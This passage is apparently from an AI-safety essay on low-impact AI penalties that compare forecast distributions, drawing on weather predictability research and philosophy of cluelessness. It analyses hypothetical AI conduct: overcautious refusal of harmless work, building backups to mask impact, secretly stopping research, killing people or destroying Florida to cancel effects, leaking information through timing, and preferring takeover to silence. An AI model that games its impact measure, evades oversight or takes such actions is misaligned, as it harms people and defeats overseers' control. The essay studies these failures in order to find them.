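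Climate scientists use a similar comparison, called event attribution, to estimate how much greenhouse gases contributed to a heatwave. They first define the event coarsely enough that it can recur, such as three days above 40 degrees across a region. Then they run a climate model many times with today's greenhouse gas levels and many times with pre-industrial levels, and count how often such an event occurs in each set of runs.

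Suppose a particular kind of heatwave occurs in 10% of simulated summers with the extra greenhouse gases and 2% without them. The gases make it five times as likely, and 1 − 0.02/0.10, or 80%, of the risk is attributable to them. The scientists don't have to match individual runs from the two sets or say which heatwaves would have occurred in a cooler world. In a low-impact AI, the switch event would take the place of the extra gases, and the gap of 8 percentage points would contribute to R.

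### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

A small disturbance stops affecting the AI's forecasts only after it has grown beyond what the AI can follow, so it matters how far ahead weather can be predicted. In the doubling map, there is no limit to how far ahead one can predict, because doubling the precision always adds one more step. But in the atmosphere, small errors grow faster than large ones. Suppose an error takes eight days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest ones, four days to reach the medium ones from the next size down, two days for the step before that, and so on. However small the error was at first, it reaches the largest systems within 16 days.

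The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found a limit of this kind in a simplified model in 1969. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, June 2026) describes how later work explains it in three stages. Tiny errors first grow rapidly in areas of convection and heavy rain, until the pattern of clouds is completely different within 6 to 12 hours. Waves then carry these differences outwards. Finally, the differences grow into larger weather systems, and after about two weeks even the largest weather patterns on the planet are unpredictable. Today's forecasts start with errors so large that their growth begins at the third stage. The first two stages would dominate only if starting errors fell to about a tenth of their present size.

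Other estimates are somewhat longer. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite simulations that started out nearly identical but lost all resemblance to each other after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Forecasts that average over an ensemble have kept some skill for about 23 days.

Vonich and Hakim's own experiments appear to go further. They used GraphCast, a weather model trained on past data, and repeatedly adjusted its starting conditions until its forecasts matched the weather that had followed. Across 732 forecasts for 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. When they optimised a smaller set for longer, the forecasts retained some skill for 33 days and stayed above the usual threshold for useful skill for 27.5 days.

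No one could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing how the weather turned out. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to another learned model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%, and the benefit peaked at four days. Much of the improvement in GraphCast therefore came from adjustments that compensated for its own flaws rather than for errors in the weather data.

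Errors in the adjusted GraphCast forecasts also doubled only every 5.8 days for most of the first two weeks. If all errors grew this slowly, each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the data would extend a forecast by about 19 days. Vonich and Hakim warn against treating the 5.8-day doubling time as the atmosphere's own rate of error growth. Other research supports their caution, having found that learned weather models do not reproduce the fast growth of very small errors.

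### Learned weather models without butterflies

*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) reported the first test of this question, a small one using Pangu-Weather. Selz and Craig made several forecasts from very slightly different starting conditions. The differences grew only slowly, with no sign of a butterfly effect.

In a 2026 study, Selz and Craig tested six learned models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, against a conventional model that calculates the weather from physical equations. They reduced the uncertainty in the starting conditions to a thousandth of its usual size. In the conventional model, the differences grew quickly where there were storms and then spread. Some of the learned models showed no rapid growth at all, as though the weather had no limit of predictability. In the others, the rapid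 growth came from numerical noise and in some cases depended on which type of processor ran the model. None of the learned models reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. The 33-day result is therefore weak evidence about whether the real atmosphere can be predicted a month ahead.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to coarse training data. The researchers trained 12 neural networks of the same design on different selections of data from Lorenz 96, a simplified model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones for small-scale processes. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well, but small errors grew too slowly. A network trained on every variable at every time step reproduced the rapid error growth, but its forecasts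 of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions with different time steps. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version gave them for only 2.0 days, although the way small errors grew in it was much closer to that of a physical model. They don't claim this growth is the real butterfly effect. They think the coarser models learn the average influence of small processes on large ones without the errors those processes would bring.

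Networks of this kind can also simulate weather backwards in time, which is relevant to Armstrong's test of whether a future reasoner could detect the AI. Conventional calculations break down when run backwards, but a network that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained for the purpose recovered large-scale weather patterns with useful skill up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts. This is some evidence against relying on chaos alone to hide the past, although Armstrong's reasoner would have to look back 50 years.

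The low-impact proposal needs coarse-graining after the AI has made its forecasts. If designers remove the small-scale processes before the AI learns to forecast, they may also remove the uncertainty those processes would have created. An AI that then made a single confident forecast for each case would again be comparing single world states. If the two forecasts fell into different cells, the total variation distance would be 1, even if the AI couldn't really predict either outcome.

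Overconfidence can also inflate the penalty in less extreme cases. Suppose the AI expects its work to raise a city's noon temperature a month later by 0.01 degrees. If the forecast has a realistic standard deviation of 5 degrees, the total variation distance is about 0.0008. If the model wrongly gives a standard deviation of 0.01 degrees, the distance is 0.38. The AI might then refuse harmless work because it overestimated how well it could predict the effects.

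Newer models produce a range of forecasts by design. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) compared 50 forecasts from each of four such models with a physics-based ensemble, over five days from one starting date. In all four, the differences between forecasts reached larger scales over time. For patterns about 4,000 kilometres across or larger, the models that began with too little spread matched the spread of the physics-based ensemble after about 12 hours.

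The forecasts were less reliable at smaller scales. At about 400 kilometres, three of the models began with roughly the right amount of variation. The fourth, NeuralGCM-ENS, began with less than a tenth of the variance in the physics-based ensemble. In a physical model, the variance would then grow quickly to the expected level, but in NeuralGCM-ENS it did not. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model's coarse resolution or its training may be responsible. A tenfold shortfall in variance makes the standard deviation about three times too small, so an AI that relied on such a forecast would overstate small differences in the wind at that scale by about a factor of three.

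## Real effects that the comparison can miss

Comparing forecasts lets an AI disturb the weather without a penalty, because the AI cannot foresee how the weather will change. The same rule might excuse real harm. A question on Arbital is whether an AI may release poison into the environment as long as it does not know who will be hurt. If so, the penalty depends on what the AI believes rather than on what it does to the world, since the poison would kill people either way.

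### A poison with unknown victims

Suppose the poison adds a one-in-a-million risk of death this year for each of 8 billion people, and the AI's forecasts account for this. Its forecast with the poison then includes 8,000 more expected deaths than its forecast without it, even though the AI can't identify any of the victims. A chaotic disturbance, by contrast, is as likely to steer a storm away from someone as towards them, so it doesn't change each person's risk or the expected number of deaths.

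Whether the penalty reflects the 8,000 deaths depends on the questions. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose the AI's forecast of that total is a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1%, or 600,000. The poison shifts the curve by 8,000, which gives a total variation distance of about 0.005. Someone who saw only the year's total could guess with 50.3% accuracy whether the AI had released the poison.

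Better forecasting would help up to a point. Even if the AI knew everyone's risk exactly and deaths were independent, the total would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7,700, and the distance would be about 0.4. But deaths are not independent, because an epidemic or a cold winter affects millions of people at once.

Narrower totals can do much better. The figures in the last two rows of this table are invented.

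| Total | Deaths expected without the poison | Standard deviation | Extra deaths | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 60 million | 600,000 | 8,000 | 0.005 |
| Deaths among a billion children | 500,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.08 |
| Deaths from this kind of poisoning | 2,000 | 200 | 8,000 | almost 1 |

Let δ be the added risk per person, p the ordinary risk and ε the forecasting error as a share of the total. When shared errors dominate, the shift in the expected death total divided by its standard deviation is δ/(εp). This ratio doesn't depend on the number of people, so counting more people doesn't make the harm easier to detect. The harm shows up in totals that are otherwise small (low p) or easy to forecast (low ε). Designers would need death totals broken down by cause, age and place as well as a grand total. A poison that slightly increased ordinary heart attacks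 would still be hard to detect.

Noise matters here because total variation compares probabilities. The expected number of deaths rises by 8,000 however uncertain the total is, so a penalty on the change in expected deaths would register the poison's effect. But designers would have to decide how heavily to penalize each death. If they divided the number of deaths by 8 billion to get a score between 0 and 1, the penalty would be 0.000001 again.

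None of this helps if the AI hasn't considered that the substance might be poisonous. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that it is, it expects 80 deaths. If its model leaves out the possibility, the two forecasts agree and the penalty is 0. People would call a company negligent for releasing an untested chemical, but R contains no term for failing to find out. Armstrong and Levinstein regard the AI's limited foresight as an advantage because it helps to separate small inadvertent effects from large deliberate ones. But an inadvertent release of toxic waste can also do great harm, and the formula doesn't adequately address Arbital's objection in that case.

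### Harms that no measurement records

An effect also goes unpenalized if no variable on the list records it. The list is meant to be broad enough that an AI can't gain great power unnoticed, but an AI can do plenty of harm without great power. Wiping out a species of deep-sea snail, for example, might not change the forecasts for air pressure, sewage or share prices. The problem may grow with the AI's abilities. Arbital warns that a list of dangerous variables works as a blacklist, which is vulnerable when an AI becomes able to affect things its designers never thought to include.

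Looking for traces in the future can also miss real effects. Armstrong and Levinstein treat the existence of a forgotten 19th-century Londoner as a clear case of low impact. Suppose someone murdered that Londoner. If nobody today can tell whether the victim ever existed, nobody can tell that the murder happened either, so the murder would also count as low impact, even though the death mattered to the victim.

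### Slightly likelier catastrophes

Suppose an AI's work raises the chance of a nuclear war this century from 1% to 1.1%. On a question about nuclear war, the gap would be 0.001. If the war would kill 4 billion people, that gap represents 4 million expected deaths. But the penalty would be the same if the AI's work made rain in Dhaka on a particular day 0.1 percentage points more likely.

Harmless traces elsewhere on the list can hide most of this small gap. If they already produce a total variation distance of 0.84, and the war is independent of them, the added risk increases the distance by at most 0.00016. The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends heavily on the starting risk. Raising the risk from 1% to 1.1% adds about 0.00007 bits, while raising it from one in a trillion to 0.1% adds about 0.028 bits, or 400 times as much, although both increases add practically the same number of expected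 deaths.

Designers could weight each outcome by its severity, but this would require the judgements about good and bad that low impact was supposed to avoid. They would also have to keep the penalty from growing faster than the probability shrinks across increasingly unlikely scenarios. If each successive scenario is half as likely as the one before but carries three times the penalty, its contribution to the expected penalty is 1.5 times as large, and the total grows without limit. Arbital describes a penalty that someone wrote on a whiteboard as a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes. An AI with that penalty would have spent all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of vast penalties.

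### Work that another AI would have done

The comparison also misses an effect that would have happened in the baseline. Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing this in the case of two AIs that share a task, where each would do all the work if the other failed to act.

Suppose two AIs have the task of building a reservoir that would flood an inhabited valley. With both AIs running, the chance of a flood is 99%. With either AI off, it is still 99%, because the other builds the reservoir alone. Each AI's penalty is therefore 0, although the chance would be 1% with both off.

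An AI might create this situation for itself. In Arbital's version, it builds a backup during one task. This seems to add no impact, because the two AIs then take the same steps the original would have taken alone. On the next task, each AI has a substitute, so each counts its own impact as minimal. Designers could make the AI count the backup's effect on later tasks, but then it would have a reason to manage its impact across tasks, for example by influencing which tasks people give it.

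Designers who restart an AI can mask its impact, just as a backup can. If there is a 95% chance that they restart it after a blocked signal, and it then does exactly what it would have done the first time, blocking the signal changes the probability of any outcome by at most 0.05, however large the effects of the AI's work.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making low-impact AIs indifferent to one another's existence and outputs. They refer to an earlier post by Armstrong, *Utility vs Probability*, which explains how to make an AI act as though an event were impossible without giving it false beliefs. Let Y be the event that the second AI is on. The first AI's expected utility from an action α is

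u(α) = P(Y)u(α|Y) + P(¬Y)u(α|¬Y).

If the designers multiply every utility given Y by 0, only the second term can affect the choice. The AI still believes that its partner is probably running, but it chooses as though the partner were off. With the partner off, the valley would have stayed dry without the first AI, so building the reservoir produces a gap of 0.98.

This works only if the AI cannot affect whether Y happens. If it can, it may try to make Y more or less likely, so the designers must add a constant that makes Y and not-Y equally attractive to it. *Utility vs Probability* points out that the right constant depends on the AI's own probability estimates, so nobody can set it from outside. The AIs must also be unable to observe each other. If a robot has to act as if its partner were off but sees it moving, Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robot to invent complicated explanations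 and behave unpredictably.

### Many small impacts

Even without backups, a large number of AIs could do serious damage together. Suppose a thousand AIs each lower a river by a millimetre to cool their computers, and the forecast of the river's level has a standard deviation of 30 centimetres. Each AI alone shifts the forecast by a total variation distance of about 0.001, but together they lower the river by a metre and shift the forecast by 0.9.

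Armstrong and Levinstein also propose indifference as the fix for this problem. It should stop the AIs from relying on one another to complete a harmful plan, but it doesn't obviously stop small effects from adding up. For an AI that ignores the other 999, the drop is still only one millimetre. Armstrong and Levinstein even use indifference to produce a large effect deliberately. In their example, two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid. Each AI supplies one coordinate and acts as though the other AI were off, in which case the laser would miss and its own impact would be low. The laser hits the asteroid because both coordinates arrive.

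Designers could instead compare a world with all thousand AIs to a world with none, and divide the permitted impact among the AIs. They would need to know how many AIs there were, which is difficult if different companies build them. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that they have only patched a particular problem. They write that repeated patching ends when people can no longer think of reasons why an idea is unsafe, which may happen before the idea is safe.

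### Whether an unforeseeable effect counts

Philosophers have argued about the more basic question of whether an effect that nobody could foresee should count in judging an act. In a 2000 paper, James Lenman imagined a bandit who raids a village in southern Germany in 100 BC and spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler.

The argument applies far beyond Richard, as Derek Shiller explains in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* (2020). Any act that changes who is born also changes who is born in later generations, and choosing a breakfast cereal can do this by altering when other people meet. Lenman was attacking consequentialism, the theory that whether an act is right depends on its consequences. He argued that if most consequences are enormous and unknowable, the theory cannot guide anyone.

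Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that remote effects neither fade nor cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or remove one unit of good, the net result will be about 80 units from zero on average. This average distance grows with the square root of the number of effects.

The expected value is still zero, and Greaves thinks it should guide decisions. For every story in which helping an old lady across the road leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The two stories should get equal probability, so together they give no reason to help her or to walk on. This strongly supports judging impact by forecasts, because Armstrong's rule of estimating first and subtracting afterwards removes chaotic effects in the same way.

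Greaves also counts an effect as foreseeable if an act changes its probability in a definite way, even if the effect remains extremely unlikely. By that standard, the poison's 8,000 deaths are foreseeable, while the result of the election decided by a voter's breakfast is not. A penalty that can't distinguish the deaths from forecasting noise therefore ignores an effect that Greaves's argument would include.

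Her argument relies on a principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle because it can contradict itself. The chance that a book taken from an unfamiliar shelf is red might be 1/2 (red or not red) or 1/10 (one of ten colours). Greaves replies that this rules out only an unrestricted principle, and that pairs of mirror-image stories are a clear case where some restricted version holds. Elinor Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), argues that nobody can defend the principle independently, but that giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality.

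A low-impact AI needs something like this principle in its probability estimates. If it arbitrarily assigned 90% probability to the story in which helping leads to a dictator and 10% to the reverse, it would report a large impact for an innocent act.

### A box that causes or prevents an atrocity

Lenman also objected that a zero reflecting ignorance should not have the same significance as a zero reflecting knowledge. This objection applies to R, which assigns a penalty of 0 both when an AI knows its act will change nothing and when it knows its act will change history but cannot tell how.

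Richard Yetter Chappell replies to Lenman in an online essay, *consequentialism and cluelessness*. He imagines a magic box that, if opened, will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one, and nobody can tell which. He thinks this ignorance does not affect which action to choose, but that anyone who cares about people should feel anguish about the box and strongly wish for more information.

The distribution comparison gives opening the box a penalty of zero because, if the two possibilities are equally likely, the chance of a holocaust is 50% whether the box is open or closed. An AI would therefore open it to obtain one more paperclip. A single-world comparison gives the maximum penalty, because opening the box certainly changes whether the holocaust happens. Chappell's position supports deciding what to do based on the forecast, but nothing in R corresponds to the wish for more information.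 If the AI could easily find out what the box does, designers would surely want it to do so before opening it.

Shiller offers a defence that depends less on ignorance. If the laws of nature involve real chance, an act leaves open a vast number of possible futures, but it may hardly change the proportion of them that have any given broad feature. Placing the three of diamonds on top of a pack doesn't change the chance of drawing it after a fair shuffle. Similarly, sparing Angie may have made Hitler's birth possible without changing the probability that someone like him would come to power.

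Shiller measures such changes with what amounts to the total variation distance. He would call a shift of 0.02 in the chance of a genocide massive, but not a shift of 10⁻²⁰. On this view, a comparison of probabilities can describe a fact about the world as well as a state of mind, which weakens the complaint about the map and the territory. But the argument assumes that chance events are common, and it covers routine acts with no lasting tendency in one direction, so it gives no reassurance about an AI that deliberately pursues a goal.

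Alan Hájek (2024) argues in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* that comparing actual consequences either makes no sense or relies on a startling assumption about what would have happened otherwise. A single-world comparison requires there to be a fact about which world would have existed without the AI, but a comparison of separate forecasts does not.

### When the reasons do not mirror each other

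Greaves distinguishes these cases of simple cluelessness from complex cluelessness, in which people have some reasons to expect an act's indirect effects to be good, other reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, both directly and through changes in birth rates, and people have serious arguments for and against a larger population. These arguments are not symmetrical, so a principle of indifference does not justify treating them as balanced.

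The penalty avoids part of this difficulty because the AI need not decide whether population growth is good. R depends on whether the population is likely to change, which the AI still has to forecast. Suppose its forecast of the population in 2100 has a standard deviation of 100 million without a bednet programme, and it thinks the programme is equally likely to add or remove 100 million people. The expected population stays the same, but very high and very low totals become more likely, so the total variation distance is about 0.21. The distribution comparison can therefore register a suspected large effect of unknown direction, provided that the effect widens the forecast.

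Choosing the probabilities is a harder problem. Greaves considers whether a rational person facing complex cluelessness should hold a whole set of probability functions instead of choosing one. The penalty would then be a range. If some functions gave a gap of 0.01 and others a gap of 0.3, designers would have to decide which to use. Using the largest gap might stop the AI from doing anything, while using the smallest would give a plan a low penalty whenever one acceptable function made it look harmless. An AI with a single probability estimator would produce a single number, even though the evidence would not determine what that number should be.

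Some philosophers doubt that even the simple cases are safe. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than she believes. Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in an essay also called *Cluelessness*, argues that people are not entitled to assume that the good and bad consequences nobody has thought of cancel out, because discovering one such consequence should change their beliefs about the rest and so break the symmetry. For an AI, two forecasts could agree only because both leave out a mechanism that nobody considered, as with the unsuspected poison.

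DiGiovanni's conclusion concerns choices that aim at the good of everyone, everywhere and for all time. He does not think it extends to much simpler problems, where people understand the mechanisms better and their comparisons don't depend on arbitrary ways of filling in missing details. His argument is therefore a much bigger problem for a penalty that claims to cover the whole future than for one that relies on forecasts of measurements over weeks or years. He also discusses "bracketing", setting aside the consequences that people are clueless about and acting on the others. A low-impact AI that considers only a limited list of measurements over a limited period does something similar, and its designers would have to justify what they left out.

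## Effects the AI can foresee, and how it may respond to the penalty

Chaos keeps an effect out of the penalty only if the AI cannot predict it. But useful work often has side effects that an intelligent system could predict, because people respond to news and discoveries in fairly regular ways. The reader who argued with Christiano in 2012 about sneezes and hurricanes ended with such an example.

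### A one-word answer that changes the world

In the example, researchers ask an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, whether a certain Turing machine halts, that is, whether a certain computer program ever finishes running. The oracle works out that it does. Someone built this machine so that showing it halts also proves a theorem. The researchers don't yet know that the theorem would lead to a new understanding in applied physics, and then to a new way of producing energy. From what it knows about psychology and economics, the oracle concludes that the research would end in one of three outcomes, each of which would greatly change the world.

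Suppose the chance of some such outcome within 30 years is 5% if the oracle is off and 60% if it answers "yes". The gap is then 0.55, even if the oracle can't predict which of the three will happen. In the hurricane example, uncertainty about the place removed the gap because each place was as likely with the AI on as with it off. Here, a "yes" raises the probability of each outcome from under 2% to 20%.

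Yudkowsky congratulated the reader and wrote that one predictable butterfly effect was enough to end the hope that every side effect would behave like the XOR of many unknown events. He would have used a different example, in which the oracle's answer leads a researcher to break up with their partner and the oracle does whatever it can to reunite them.

He was right that not every side effect is chaotic. But Christiano had claimed only that chaotic effects are small, and the example of a foreseeable revolution in energy doesn't contradict that. An impact penalty is also supposed to count such a revolution. How the AI may respond to the penalty is a harder problem.

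### Outputting nothing

Armstrong expected an AI in this position to output nothing, as in his example of the share index. The reader thought this would not solve the problem, because a refusal might reveal how significant the answer was. Also, if the oracle failed, its makers would move on to their next plan, probably another prototype with different restrictions, which the first oracle could not control.

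Another comment explained how designers could avoid penalizing the AI for silence. A random event occasionally replaces the AI's output with a blank, and the baseline is the world in which this has happened. If the AI chooses to output a blank and the designers destroy every trace of its reasoning, people see exactly what they would have seen in the baseline.

This holds even if people draw conclusions from the blank. Suppose the random event replaces one output in a million, and the AI withholds one answer in a thousand because its effects would be momentous. Anyone who sees a blank can be 99.9% sure that the AI has withheld something, and may start looking for it. But they would do the same after a random blank, because they can't tell the two apart. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so the penalty is 0 even though withholding the answer had consequences. The AI can therefore fall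 back on silence without penalty, but silence can still do harm.

### Cancelling the effect

Yudkowsky feared a more active response. In his story, the oracle answers "yes", and seeing the word makes someone sneeze. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. When the oracle realises this, it breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

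If the oracle had foreseen this before answering, it could have stayed silent. The danger is greater if it finds out afterwards, when it can no longer choose silence. Suppose it has already earned its full point for a correct answer and μ is 2. It then learns from new data that Florida has a 1% chance of destruction, when it would have had a 99% chance without the answer. If the oracle does nothing, the gap between these probabilities is 0.98 and its score is 1 − 2 × 0.98 = −0.96. If it destroys Florida at the expected time, that gap disappears, and the oracle does better as long as the rest of its plan produces a gap below 0.98.

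Armstrong's rule of taking the largest gap over time penalizes an AI that seizes the world and restores it later, but it doesn't prevent this kind of offsetting. The gap would open only on the day the hurricane fails to arrive, so an AI that destroys Florida by then avoids it. Christiano replied that his own version ruled out this behavior because it counted only effects within an hour of the question. That limit removes the AI's motive for destroying Florida, but it also leaves any harm after the hour unpenalized.

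In an example from Arbital, the AI cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the annual number of deaths constant, which cancels the benefit that people wanted. Cancer kills roughly 10 million of the 60 million people who die each year, so a cure would shift the forecast of total deaths far outside its usual range, and killing 10 million people would bring it back.

More detailed measurements make it harder for the AI to cancel a cancer cure's effects by killing people. If the list records deaths by cause, the AI must kill people in ways that doctors would mistake for cancer. If it also records age and place, the victims must closely resemble the cured patients. As the list grows, cancelling the cure's effects becomes more and more like undoing the cure, which gains the AI nothing unless its goal counts patients as cured even if they die the next day.

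### Keeping the world on its old path

Yudkowsky also predicted that a penalty on coarse measurements would lead the AI to deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel butterfly effects and force the world back onto the path it would have taken. Arbital describes similar plans, in which the AI might edit its programmers so that they behave as if it had done nothing, or spread across galaxies to hold everything there in its expected state. It might also use its first task to set up a weather-control system, so that its later tasks wouldn't disturb the weather.

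Comparing distributions gives the AI little reason to control the weather. In the earlier example, steering the hurricane to one of the ten places would create a large gap between the distributions. The AI could avoid this by choosing the place at random, but the gap is already 0 if it leaves the weather alone. To keep the gap at 0, the weather-control system would also have to leave no predictable trace.

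The AI can, however, foresee what the programmers will do. If they would publish a paper only after hearing its answer, making them keep quiet removes a real difference between the outcome distributions. Armstrong conceded that an AI might resort to nanotechnology if none of the measurements registered it and the penalty averaged deviations over time. If the penalty instead used many chaotic measurements and took the maximum deviation over every moment, he expected an AI that could unravel the chaos to do nothing. He acknowledged that this would not protect people from "some types of miracle science".

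### What a bounded goal guarantees

Christiano answered the nanotechnology objection more generally. An AI whose goal score cannot exceed 1 will never accept an expected penalty above 1 if it can do nothing without penalty. Designers therefore need a penalty that is reliably at least 1 for massive nanotechnology but small enough that some useful action still scores better than doing nothing. He thought this was not so hard if the designers had chosen measurements that the AI should affect very little.

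The argument limits the measured penalty that the AI accepts, but not how much power the AI uses to keep that measurement low. This table illustrates the difference with the oracle's options. A correct answer earns 1 point, μ is 2, and the gaps in the last two rows are invented.

| What the oracle does | Goal score (u) | Measured gap (R) | Total (u − 2R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
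| Answers "yes" | 1 | 0.55 | −0.1 |
| Answers, then secretly stops the research; the list misses the interference | 1 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Answers, then secretly stops the research; the list registers the interference | 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 |

If the list registers the interference, the oracle stays silent, as Christiano argued it should. Otherwise it answers and then interferes, and the bound on its goal does not stop it. The guarantee therefore depends on how good the measurements are. It also applies only while doing nothing remains possible, and the oracle lost that option when it answered.

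Yudkowsky raised another difficulty with the null action, the output that counts as doing nothing. An AI that always chose it could still pursue its goal by varying anything the definition ignored, such as the timing of its display or the radiation from its circuits. For example, if it could show a blank screen at any of 1,024 moments, its choice of moment could carry ten bits of information to someone outside. If the AI can predict how that person will use the information, the result may appear as a difference between the forecasts, but again only if the list includes something that the result changes.

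### How better prediction enlarges the penalty

The same act can incur a larger penalty only because the AI has become better at forecasting. Suppose its work moves a storm's expected landfall by 10 kilometres. If the forecast position has a standard deviation of 200 kilometres, the total variation distance is about 0.02. For the same 10-kilometre shift, the distance is about 0.2 with a standard deviation of 20 kilometres and about 0.99 with one of 2 kilometres.

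Better prediction also extends the period over which the AI has to count its effects. Vonich and Hakim describe their 33-day result as an existence proof because it shows that some starting conditions keep a model's forecasts accurate for that long. If this were also true of the real atmosphere, and an AI could find such conditions in advance, its small disturbances could produce gaps between outcome distributions well after the two-week point at which forecasts usually lose their value.

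Armstrong thought this was safe because an AI that foresees more effects has more reason to stay idle. That is true only if staying idle carries no penalty. In Armstrong and Levinstein's version, the baseline is a world in which the AI never came on, but an AI that is switched on but idle still warms the air. If it could predict the effects of that heat, it would be penalized even for staying idle.

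Suppose silence produces a gap of 0.9 and a takeover produces a gap of 1. With μ = 2, silence scores −1.8, while a takeover that fully achieves the goal scores 1 − 2 = −1. The AI therefore prefers the takeover, and μ would have to be above 10 for it to prefer silence. An AI with perfect foresight would be certain of one outcome if it were on and of a different one if it were off. Every option, including silence, would then have a gap of 1, and no value of μ would affect its choice. The penalty would be flat, as in a single-world comparison, but only after the AI had become extremely capable.

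Christiano's sketch suggests running the AI in either case and letting a quantum measurement decide whether its actions pass through a switch or have no effect. The computer then gives off heat in both worlds, so an AI that outputs nothing can match the baseline much more closely.

### A planned lightning strike

The weather also provides the clearest case in which the penalty should depend on what the AI can foresee. Arbital describes an AI that destroys a target with lightning. A single-world comparison of atmospheres adds almost no penalty for aiming the lightning, because even painting a car brings the distance close to its maximum.

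Suppose a particular field has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being struck by lightning this afternoon if the AI is off. An AI that disturbs the air by accident cannot predict whether this makes a strike there more or less likely, so its forecast remains 1 in 1,000. If it plans to cause a strike and has a 90% chance of succeeding, its forecast rises to 0.9, which is 0.899 higher than with the AI off. The difference would be the same if the field were empty and nobody cared about the result.

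The list has to include the location of each lightning strike. If it includes only the total number of strikes in the country, and the forecast of that total has a standard deviation of 1,000, one extra strike produces a gap of about 0.0004. Damage to the target might still reveal the attack, but an AI that wanted to kill someone and make it look like an accident could exploit the omission.

### How realistic it is to steer a storm

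Recent simulations suggest that an AI might not need much force to steer the weather. Hakim and Agrawal (*Gray Swan Factory*, 2026) looked for small changes to the atmosphere that would turn ordinary hurricanes into storms like Sandy, which made an unusual westward turn and struck the US east coast in 2012. They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with a learned component. The model can calculate how each part of the starting conditions affects the result, so a program could adjust those conditions a thousand times, bringing the storm closer to the target each time.

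The main example was Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in 2022. With the adjusted starting conditions, the simulated storm turned west and reached the American coast within two days. Its central pressure was 919 hectopascals, compared with 940 for Sandy (lower pressure means a stronger storm). The method also worked for four other hurricanes, over two to four days.

Hakim and Agrawal then ran 1,000 forecasts of Fiona with random disturbances of similar size. None came close to the storm produced by the designed disturbance, and they differed mostly in how far the storm had moved along its usual track. A comparison of outcome distributions needs to distinguish accidental disturbances, which spread a forecast a little, from a designed one, which moves the storm to a chosen place. A penalty based on the size of the disturbance would be about the same for both.

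The experiment doesn't show that anyone could do this to a real hurricane. The model's grid was too coarse to represent a hurricane's core, and its ordinary forecast of Fiona was much weaker than the real storm. Most of the effect came from changes to a large trough in the jet stream, which people have no obvious way to make. The altered trough was also close to the coldest on record for the time of year. But two finer versions of the model produced similar storms from the same starting conditions, so the result did not depend on one resolution.

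Other research gives some reason to think that the effects of such designed disturbances are not due only to flaws in a learned model. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) describes disturbances, found with the learned weather model FuXi, that also strongly changed the forecast tracks of tropical cyclones in WRF, a conventional physical model.

Some scientists want to use this sensitivity to protect people. In *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, Huang, Liu and Lall (2026) propose diverting dangerous weather with small, precisely timed disturbances, and tested this in Aurora, another learned model. *'Weather jiujitsu' could help us combat extreme weather* (ASU News, 2026) describes a simulation in which a disturbance sent Hurricane Sandy out to sea.

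Liu, Huang and Lall (2026), in *Targeted adaptive chaos control of regimes and eddy strength*, worked with two much simpler models by Lorenz. In one, the system's state switches unpredictably between two regions. Their program kept it in one region for 2,000 steps by intervening at only 201 of them, almost always with less than 0.03% of the system's energy. When the system started close to the boundary between the regions, early control failed or required much larger interventions. Liu and colleagues call the extension to real weather a thought experiment and say someone still has to find practical ways to create the disturbances.

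Chaos also makes steering difficult, because a system that responds strongly to small disturbances is hard to predict. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, criticise earlier studies for assuming perfect prediction. In their own simulation, the controller received only imperfect observations of the cyclone. Every hour for three days, it took in new observations, made 100 forecasts one hour ahead, and chose where to remove water vapour from the air near the sea.

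The cyclone weakened in five of the six versions Sawada and colleagues tried. Each intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier proposal to cool the ocean. But the aim was only to raise the central pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals, and removing the water vapour was equivalent to cutting evaporation by 25% to 50%. They did not estimate how often the method would succeed, and they do not claim that it is practical.

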